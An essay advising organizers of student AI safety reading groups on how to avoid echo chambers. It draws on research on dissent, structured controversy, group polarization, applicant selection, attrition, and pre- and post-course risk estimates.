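A hidden ballot needs only paper and a pack of cards. Each participant draws a playing card and writes the card on the ballot instead of a name. An organizer pairs ballots that differ and calls out each pair of cards, so that people reveal their votes only to one partner. The organizer could work out who voted how by watching the pairs form, so a second organizer should handle the ballots if the group has one. The facilitator then picks the statements that split the group most, without giving the numbers. The group sees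 both sets of results only after everyone votes again at the end under the same card. People who did not change their minds can say so on the second ballot without disappointing anyone, which is harder when the facilitator asks aloud for takeaways.

In Princeton University's AI safety seminar, *COS 598A* (2025), the audience scores a research paper before and after a debate about it. A student presents the paper in eight minutes or less. Two proponents then argue for accepting it and two critics argue against, as reviewers for a conference would, before the whole class joins in. The instructors share both sets of results. The permitted scores are 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10, which leaves no midpoint, so everybody has to lean towards accepting or rejecting the paper. Critics can't just call the experiments unconvincing but have to name the missing experiment.

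A reading group could easily adopt that rule and the scale. It should compare individual ballots as well as averages, because an average can stay the same when half the room moves up and the other half moves down. It can't copy the incentives, though, because the debates count for 35% of a Princeton student's grade and a reading group doesn't give grades.

### Pairing people who really disagree

The psychologist Charlan Nemeth has found that playing devil's advocate, which a facilitator will be tempted to do when no one disagrees, is a poor substitute for real dissent. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes the design of one experiment. Participants considered a compensation case and exchanged arguments with people whose messages the experimenters had written in advance. Each participant favored low compensation and learned that two others agreed. A third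 person either agreed too or argued for high compensation. Some participants believed that this dissenter was sincere, while others received the same arguments knowing that the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate.

In *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) found that people who faced a devil's advocate mainly thought of more support for the view they already held. In a further experiment, they measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions and compared a sincere dissenter with three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose real opinion matched the assigned role, one whose real opinion contradicted it, and one whose opinion nobody knew. The sincere dissenter did better than all three. These were short laboratory exercises, but the finding probably carries over to a student group, where members usually know what the facilitator really thinks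 and can tell when the facilitator is playing a role.

The organizer should first look for real differences on the ballots. Two people who both worry about AI may still disagree about whether good AIs will protect us from bad ones. If everyone agrees, a text by someone who believes the opposite is better than having a member pretend to disagree. One sincere dissenter can make it easier for others to speak. Nemeth says in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making* that a majority's power comes from unanimity, and that even a dissenter who is wrong frees people from it.

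### Stating the other person's case

Before two partners argue, each explains the other's view and the reasons for it, revising the explanation until the other accepts it. *Discussion Norms*, which one fellowship adapted from guidelines by the philosopher David Chalmers, recommends working out what the other person thinks and why, and looking for the crux, the point on which the disagreement depends. Suppose one person thinks good AIs will protect us because companies will run many systems that check one another. Her partner replies that systems with similar training will share the same flaws. Once each has explained the other's view, they may find that they disagree only about how often such systems fail together, which researchers can test.

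*Constructive Controversy* (Johnson, Johnson and Smith, 2000) describes the best-known classroom version of assigned disagreement. Students work in groups of four, with each pair assigned a side whatever its members believe. The pairs prepare and present their cases, argue freely, and then swap sides and make the best case for the position they have been attacking. Finally, they stop arguing for either side and write a joint report. A reading group can leave out the report, since having to agree on one would bring back the pressure to conform.

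In the authors' meta-analysis, students who followed this procedure did better on achievement and decision quality than students who sought quick agreement, by an average of 0.68 standard deviations across 15 studies. They did better than students in ordinary debates by 0.40 across six studies. They also understood opposing views better than students who sought agreement, by 0.91 across nine studies, but better than students in debates by only 0.22, and only two studies made that comparison.

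These figures probably overstate what a reading group would gain. The method's advocates did much of the research themselves, and some of the participants were children. In *Can conflict be constructive?* (1981), Smith, Johnson and Johnson assigned 84 sixth-graders to structured controversy, solitary study, or groups told to avoid arguing. Structured controversy did best, but a group told not to argue is much easier to outperform than a good open discussion. Johnson and colleagues also found that the method works only when people are cooperating. In a competitive setting, it tends to make them reject both the opposing idea and the person who holds it.

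Assigned roles seem to work in the research by Johnson and colleagues but fail in Nemeth's experiments. Nemeth studied the listeners, while Johnson and colleagues studied students who had all argued both sides themselves. Arguing an assigned position may therefore teach the speaker much more than it teaches the listeners.

It may also change what the player believes. Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck (2025), in *The Ideological Turing Test for Moderation of Outgroup Affective Animosity*, asked 203 people, mostly students, to defend either their own position or the opposite one on divisive policies such as abortion law. Judges then guessed who was pretending. Participants who wrote in favor of the opposite position moved 0.91 standard deviations toward it or toward the middle, and those who debated it in an anonymous chat moved 0.51. Part of the change remained two to six weeks later. How well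 people argued made no difference. The researchers assigned sides at random but ran the debates before the writing sessions, so the larger shift from writing may come from other differences between the writers and the debaters.

Asking only the skeptics to make the case for AI risk nudges them toward that view, even if the exercise looks fair. To avoid this, both partners need to take a turn arguing the other's side.

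### Group discussion without polarization

When the pairs come back together, people who already lean the same way may push each other further. For *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie brought together 63 citizens of Colorado. Groups from mostly liberal Boulder and from conservative Colorado Springs discussed global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. The liberals became more liberal on all three issues and the conservatives more conservative. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), by the same researchers, reports that opinions within the groups also became more alike, even when people stated them anonymously. A reading group can therefore use a secret ballot to detect polarization, but not to prevent it.

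Later experiments suggest that discussion rules matter. In *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?* (2019), researchers sorted people by their attitude to a linguistic minority and randomly gave some of the like-minded groups deliberative norms, generally rules about giving reasons, listening and showing respect. Like-minded groups polarized when they talked freely but not when they had these norms. Grönlund and colleagues found that people with anti-immigrant attitudes became more tolerant even after deliberating only with each other. Jachimowicz and Puppe, in *Deliberation in group decisions*, had groups divide money and found that discussion moderated the choices of both like-minded and mixed groups. According to *Deliberation and Polarization*, an account of the experiment with 216 participants, this moderating effect disappeared once people decided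 alone again.

*Deliberation and polarization* (2023), a review of 80 studies, found that polarization increased in 56% of the studies without a facilitator and 24% of those with one. It increased in seven of the 11 studies of like-minded groups, but in about a quarter of the studies of mixed groups. The reviewers warn that participants may have sensed what the facilitators hoped to find, and that journals may favor results that fit their discipline's expectations. Political scientists mostly reported that discussion reduces polarization, while social psychologists mostly reported the reverse.

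A student AI safety group resembles the like-minded groups in these studies, because most people who join are already worried. But its members meet for weeks, make friends and may want jobs in the field, whereas 71 of the 80 studies measured opinions immediately after the discussion. Members also choose to come, a problem that *Promoting Students' Engagement in Civil Dialogue* raises about a pilot program of online conversations, where the improvement may have come from the kind of student who signs up. An organizer can reasonably expect polarization to be a risk and clear rules to help, but can't assume the effects will be the same size as in the studies.

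The facilitator should ask people for their reasons whether or not they agree with the room. "Superintelligence would obviously resist shutdown" needs as much defense as "we could just turn it off". This also lets the facilitator push back on bad ideas without singling out the skeptics. Johnson and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an opponent's ideas if the opponent criticizes their argument while affirming their competence.

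### Keeping a log of objections

In the last ten minutes, participants name objections that nobody has answered. Someone records each one in a log, in the objector's own words, with the name of a person who will look into it. That person should not always be the objector, or doubters will learn that speaking up means extra work. The log makes it harder to thank a critic and move on, as the organizers in the 2022 essay did.

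The next meeting opens with the most important entry in the log. The entry stays open until the person who raised it decides the reply is good enough. BlueDot's session plans set aside the first 15 minutes for open questions about the new readings, so a group that follows them could use part of that time for the log. An entry that stays open all semester doesn't mean the group has failed, and several such entries would make a good list of topics for a guest.

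### The facilitator's own view

Facilitators of AI safety groups usually think AI risk is serious, and participants will guess this even if the facilitator pretends to be neutral. A hidden opinion can also affect which objections the facilitator presses. But if the facilitator states it early, participants may defer to it. Levy and colleagues point out that people who are unsure may follow whoever they take to be the expert, and that if they all pick the same expert, it looks just like agreement. A student who is three months ahead of the others can easily become that expert.

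The best compromise is for facilitators to delay sharing their own views. At the first meeting, they can say that they have a view and will share it after the second vote with anyone who asks. When they do, they should give their reasons, how confident they are and the objection that troubles them most.

In a post on BlueDot Impact's blog, Chris, who facilitates its biosecurity course, advises writing out the "correct" answer to each exercise beforehand and refining it afterwards. He finds it easier to challenge participants constructively when he has a benchmark for their answers. This is good advice for questions that have an answer, such as what a paper claims or what an experiment measured. On a contested question, a facilitator with one model answer may treat every other answer as a mistake. It would be better to prepare the strongest answer on each side and note what evidence would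 favor one over the other. Chris also posts a link for anonymous feedback at every session, which would let participants report a facilitator who pushes too hard.

Facilitators also have to decide when to stop an argument. CEA's tips for facilitators recommend moving to a safer topic if a conversation may be becoming controversial, because uncomfortable people rarely say so. This makes sense when a discussion turns into remarks about someone's religion or background, but in a discussion of AI risk it would mean abandoning the subject of the meeting. The person most likely to be silently uncomfortable may also be the only doubter in the room, and changing the topic would not help them. McCurdy's advice in the same collection is more useful here. When everyone agrees, McCurdy suggests asking whether anyone disagrees or can think of a reason someone might.

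Another tip is to limit an exchange between two people to about two rounds before bringing in someone else. This stops a pair of enthusiasts from taking over, but it can cut off an objection just as it becomes interesting. The facilitator can add the objection to the log before moving on.

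## Who joins, who leaves, and how to detect an echo chamber

Good facilitation can only bring out disagreements that exist among the people in the room. Organizers influence who those people are by choosing applicants and, usually without meaning to, by affecting who stops coming.

### Choosing applicants

In 2024, organizers from 13 AI safety groups shared their experiences of running one. After a meeting in June, they asked organizers at 11 universities to write separate accounts of what had worked, so that people wouldn't copy each other's opinions. They received seven accounts. At a workshop in August, around 15 organizers voted on 21 claims based on those accounts and marked the ones they wanted to discuss. Some totals include half votes, presumably from undecided people.

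| Claim | Agreed | Disagreed | Wanted to discuss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept fewer than half of applicants to the intro fellowship | 9 | 2 | 5 |
| Mention existential or catastrophic risk in advertising | 9 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Be as truthful as possible in outreach, including being "doomy" | 3.5 | 8 | 8 |
| Do the readings during the session | 9 | 2 | 0 |

All the organizers also agreed that groups should be selective about membership, hold members-only events and remove inactive members. This is their opinion, and nobody tested whether selective groups do better.

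Organizers have sensible reasons to be selective. Students have little time, so a small team does better running one or two programs well, and a discussion group suffers when half its members stop coming. An application that takes at least 15 minutes puts off people who would probably have dropped out. Members-only retreats and research projects give people a reason to finish the course.

The same filters can remove doubters. A student who suspects that AI risk is overblown has less reason to spend 15 minutes on a form, and an interviewer looking for motivation may mistake doubt for low motivation. These organizers rejected choosing talent over motivation by 9 votes to 3. If people have to finish the intro fellowship to become members, someone who quits over an unanswered objection also can't join the later members-only reading groups, where the objection might be considered more carefully.

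Organizers' selection criteria probably matter more than how many people they turn away. Some groups require applicants to be at least in their third year and to have taken a machine learning course. That excludes most students, but those admitted have probably heard other views of AI from their professors.

MATS, a research fellowship to which student groups often refer their members, has used a more worrying criterion: how closely an applicant's ranking of AI risks matched a reference ordering. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* describes this score, which ran from 0 to 100 in the summer 2026 application and was meant to find people who work on AI safety for the right reasons. Student groups should not copy it, because an applicant who had thought hard and ranked the risks differently would score worse than one who had memorized the usual order.

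It is also unclear how well application scores predict engagement. Yale's EA group recommended selective fellowships until its organizers noticed that a couple of people who had barely got in became extremely engaged. In *Yale EA's fellowship application scores were not predictive*, McCurdy and Woodside found no correlation between scores and later engagement, and tentatively withdrew the advice. A commenter objected that they had data only on admitted students. The scores might still have distinguished those students from rejected applicants.

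Organizers at the London School of Economics found that applicants who scored higher for open-mindedness later engaged less. *LSE EA's fellowship application scores moderately predicted* suggests that open-minded students may prefer reading widely to going to every social event, though a commenter suspected that the scores measured something else. If the organizers' explanation is right, a group that selects for engagement will tend to turn away the people most likely to disagree.

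### Being honest in publicity

The 2022 guide for organizers suggested leaving "existential risk" out of publicity. Two years later, organizers overwhelmingly thought groups should be open about it. Being open may put off some skeptics, but participants who discover the group's main concern halfway through a course have good reason to feel steered.

An organizer in Buenos Aires said the group benefited from not emphasizing catastrophe at first. A physics professor who came to learn about reducing bias in her research became a regular. She might have ignored a poster about extinction. A group can advertise several risks to attract people like her, as long as catastrophe is one of them.

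The vote on being "doomy" is hard to interpret because the claim combined honesty with tone. An organizer who voted no may have wanted to hide how worried the group is. But the organizer may instead have thought extinction unlikely, and so seen nothing gloomy to report, or have been willing to answer any question frankly but disliked alarming posters. Two separate questions would have been better, one on whether organizers should tell applicants how likely they think a catastrophe is and one on whether publicity should sound alarmed. Only a no to the first would be a reason to distrust a group.

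### The people who leave

The 2022 essay that introduced Alice and Bob also explains why organizers rarely learn that they are driving people away. Organizers can easily count committed members, but someone who comes to one talk and never returns doesn't usually explain why. If an organizer asks, the person may give a vague answer to end the conversation. Others never come because they hear from friends that the group is a cult.

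The essayist connected this to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people treat it as a target. The movement's strategists wanted it to grow and to reason well. By the time these goals reached a student one year into university, they had become an instruction to have more highly engaged members by summer. The essayist's evidence was mostly the experience of friends, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because any group that counts only its members will miss the people it lost.

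Banerjee's behavior at Columbia fits this description. He writes in *University EA Groups Need Fixing* that he encouraged the participants who had chosen AI safety to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced fellowships, but did not follow up with the rest of the cohort.

A group can look as if it has changed its mind just because some members left. Suppose eight members put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 percent. The mean is about 20 percent and the median is 15. If the three members with the lowest estimates leave, the mean and median both rise to 30, although nobody has changed their estimate. The remaining five are also more alike than the original eight, so their later discussions are more likely to push them toward more extreme views.

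An organizer who sees only the two averages can't tell this apart from persuasion. Comparing each person's first and last answers shows that the five who stayed did not change their answers. Comparing the first answers of those who left and those who stayed shows where the change in the average came from.

Many people leave because of exams or a clash with another class, and attendance falls even in well-run courses. *AI Alignment June 2024 course retrospective* (Jones, 2024) reports that 67% of participants attended the eighth session of BlueDot Impact's course, down from 71% in the previous round. BlueDot suspects that adding a week to the course caused the drop. Explanations like these are probably enough if the people who left began with much the same views as those who stayed, but if most of them were skeptics, the organizer should find out why they left.

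### What counts as evidence of groupthink

In the last week of a fellowship that Banerjee led, he asked the five participants which problem they thought was most pressing. One chose climate change, two chose global health and two chose AI safety. Neither of the two who chose AI safety had a background in AI, and he concluded that something had probably gone wrong.

One commenter replied that two out of five is not strong evidence of groupthink, and would rather know whether the two could explain their reasons in their own words or just repeated phrases they had heard. Another asked whether people also need a background in climate science before deciding that climate change matters most. Both objections are good. Three of the five had rejected the conclusion that the course supposedly pushed, and a student can defer to society about climate change as easily as to a facilitator about AI.

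Asking members to explain their reasons is a better test for an echo chamber than counting how many share a conclusion, but people can learn to pass it without being persuaded. In 2022, a Finnish data scientist with a master's degree and several years of work in machine learning described taking the AGI Safety Fundamentals course to find out why others worried about AI. She said little at first but gradually talked more, and her friends in EA began to respond more warmly to her views. She would have looked like a success to a facilitator. But she was speaking as a version of herself that she called "me but AI safety compatible", who knew the right terms and comparisons. Her real intuitions hardly changed, and after meetings she felt relieved that nobody had noticed.

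Follow-up questions can expose some of this, which is why CEA's interviewers present counterarguments to people who want to run a university group. McCurdy wrote that her team sometimes accepted people who didn't understand an important argument, as long as they knew they didn't understand it. She admitted that the team sometimes made the wrong choice.

AI safety groups could use the same kind of interview for new organizers. An interviewer might ask what the best argument against the applicant's view is, who makes it, and how the applicant would reply. "I don't know" is an acceptable answer to the last question. Ordinary participants should not have to pass this test, since they are joining to learn the arguments.

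### A check that a small group can run

At the first and last meetings, participants write down how likely they think it is that AI will cause a specified outcome by a specified year, and their main reason. They put the same private code word on both sheets so the organizer can match them without names. Unlike the weekly ballots, these sheets cover the whole course, and the organizer should collect them from everyone who started it, including those who left.

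The sheet should ask each member for two estimates, one based on their own understanding of the arguments and one that also takes other people's opinions into account. Neel Nanda makes this distinction in *How I Formed My Own Views About AI Safety* (2022). The difference between the two estimates shows how much a member is deferring. If the first estimates vary and the second ones are nearly identical, members still think differently but trust the same authorities. Recording both also helps prevent a cascade, in which each person counts the others' borrowed opinions as independent support.

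The answer format needs to stay the same between polls, because small changes to it can affect the answers. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* (Grace, 2024) describes four informal polls that Katja Grace and Nathan Young ran for AI Impacts. About 570 Americans estimated the risk from AI before and after reading an argument for it. People gave lower estimates when they chose from ranges than when they typed a number or used a slider. With a slider, they also changed their answers more often in both directions, perhaps because they could not find the same spot again.

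Some of the answers made little sense. One participant rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, then lowered their estimate from 26% to 0%. As a control, the pollsters included the claim that AI might contribute substantially to music production, presented as an argument that AI threatens humanity. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the eleven arguments. Estimates from people who have spent weeks on the subject should be more stable, but a change of a few percentage points is still not meaningful.

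Organizers should therefore look at the spread of estimates and the written reasons as well as the average:

| Change over the course | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Most people who stayed raised their estimates | They met a good argument or there was alarming news | Whether their reasons changed too |
| The average rose but nobody who stayed moved | Several people had timetable clashes | The first answers of people who left |
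| Estimates moved closer together | People had understood the question differently | Whether they now give one reason in the same words |
| Nobody mentions an objection they can't answer | The group dealt with the objections it had | Whether members can state a skeptic's case |

The group should also interview people who left, preferably through someone who does not run it and won't try to win them back. Useful questions include when they first thought of leaving, whether they felt unable to say something, and how they would describe the group to a friend. An anonymous form may get franker answers. The interviewer should also contact people who applied but never came.

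With eight members, these results can't prove much, because one person moving from 10% to 50% raises the average by five points. Even with the larger audience at Harvard, Kestin and Soares treat the drop in the experts' estimates as weak evidence, since it came from two people, and two coin tosses both come up tails a quarter of the time. Of the 129 people who answered their survey beforehand, 40 did not answer afterwards, and the main analysis leaves them out. Several groups using the same sheet could pool their results, and Kairos is well placed to organize this because it supports so many groups.

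Neither BlueDot nor any student group seems to have published participants' estimates of the risk before and after a course, so there is nothing to compare the results with. BlueDot has published career outcomes for its 2022 alignment course. Of 342 people it accepted, 18 were working on AI safety at the start and 123 about two years later. These figures are useful to a funder, but they don't show whether the participants had good reasons for choosing that work.

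Jones also covers project quality, ratings of the readings and how well participants understood the material. He judged critical thinking mainly from interviews and facilitators' impressions, and thought the discussions helped somewhat. He lists participants "failing to grasp the impact of catastrophic risks" as a common failure of the course. A course can reasonably want participants to understand its subject, but someone who understands the argument and rejects it should not count as a failure. An evaluation needs to record misunderstanding and disagreement separately.

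ERA, a fellowship for research on existential risk, asked its fellows about its culture. Their answers suggested that events with speakers from a range of perspectives had contributed to a truth-seeking atmosphere. Such questions are worth asking, but members of an echo chamber might give equally positive answers because they wouldn't know which views they weren't hearing.

### Whether members should end up agreeing

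If discussion normally moved informed people closer to agreement, lasting disagreement would suggest that a group had discussed badly. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion has this effect through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree study their disagreement together. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes how 11 skeptics and 11 people worried about AI spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting events. The worried participants were experts whom Open Philanthropy staff and others in EA had recommended.

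At the start, the median skeptic put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 0.10%, and the median worried participant put it at 25%. By the end, the medians were 0.12% and 20%, and many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments they had heard. The groups remained far apart even though the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31 hours, about as long as an eight-week intro fellowship takes.

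Rosenberg and colleagues found that each group could summarize the other's arguments well, so the groups didn't simply misunderstand each other. A reader did notice that the skeptics had left out the worried group's first point, that human survival requires many things to go right. The two sides also agreed on a good deal. Both thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. Over the next thousand years, the skeptics put the chance of extinction or some other very bad outcome from AI at 30% and the worried group at 40%.

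Much of the remaining disagreement was about how fast the world changes and how far to trust a long theoretical argument. The skeptics wanted to see dangerous abilities demonstrated. They made their forecasts three years before AI agents broke into real systems, so they might give different numbers now. But the study shows that capable people can discuss AI risk for weeks, understand each other and still disagree.

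Researchers in other adversarial collaborations report more change in their beliefs, though they rarely switch sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* found that about 34% of those asked reported some change in belief, 24% reported none and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when their own theory held and when their opponent's did.

Newcomers have weaker opinions than these participants, so a reading group can expect them to change their views more, but not to arrive at the same estimate. A better sign of success than agreement is that members who disagree can name the claim they disagree about and the evidence that would change their minds.

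Some members will finish without a view, and organizers can do harm by demanding one. When Nanda was entering the field, people told him to form his own view of AI safety instead of relying on others. He thought this meant that before graduating he had to settle questions experts disagreed about, and the pressure nearly made him give up on the field. He later concluded that people can act on someone else's judgment while their own develops, and that it was fine to disagree with impressive researchers. His favorite way of learning was to paraphrase a researcher's view back to them and ask what he had missed, which also showed him where he was only deferring.

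The Finnish data scientist had more to lose by reaching a conclusion. If AI risk was real, most of her colleagues and teachers were wrong. If it wasn't, she might have to leave a movement she loved, and she feared that her friends there would think less of her. Reading more did not help. She finally asked those friends whether they would still want her in the group if she decided that AI safety wasn't important. After a few hours of discussion they said yes, unless she started actively working against it. An organizer could tell every new member at the first meeting that they will still be welcome if they decide AI safety isn't important, preferably without making an exception for those who work against it.
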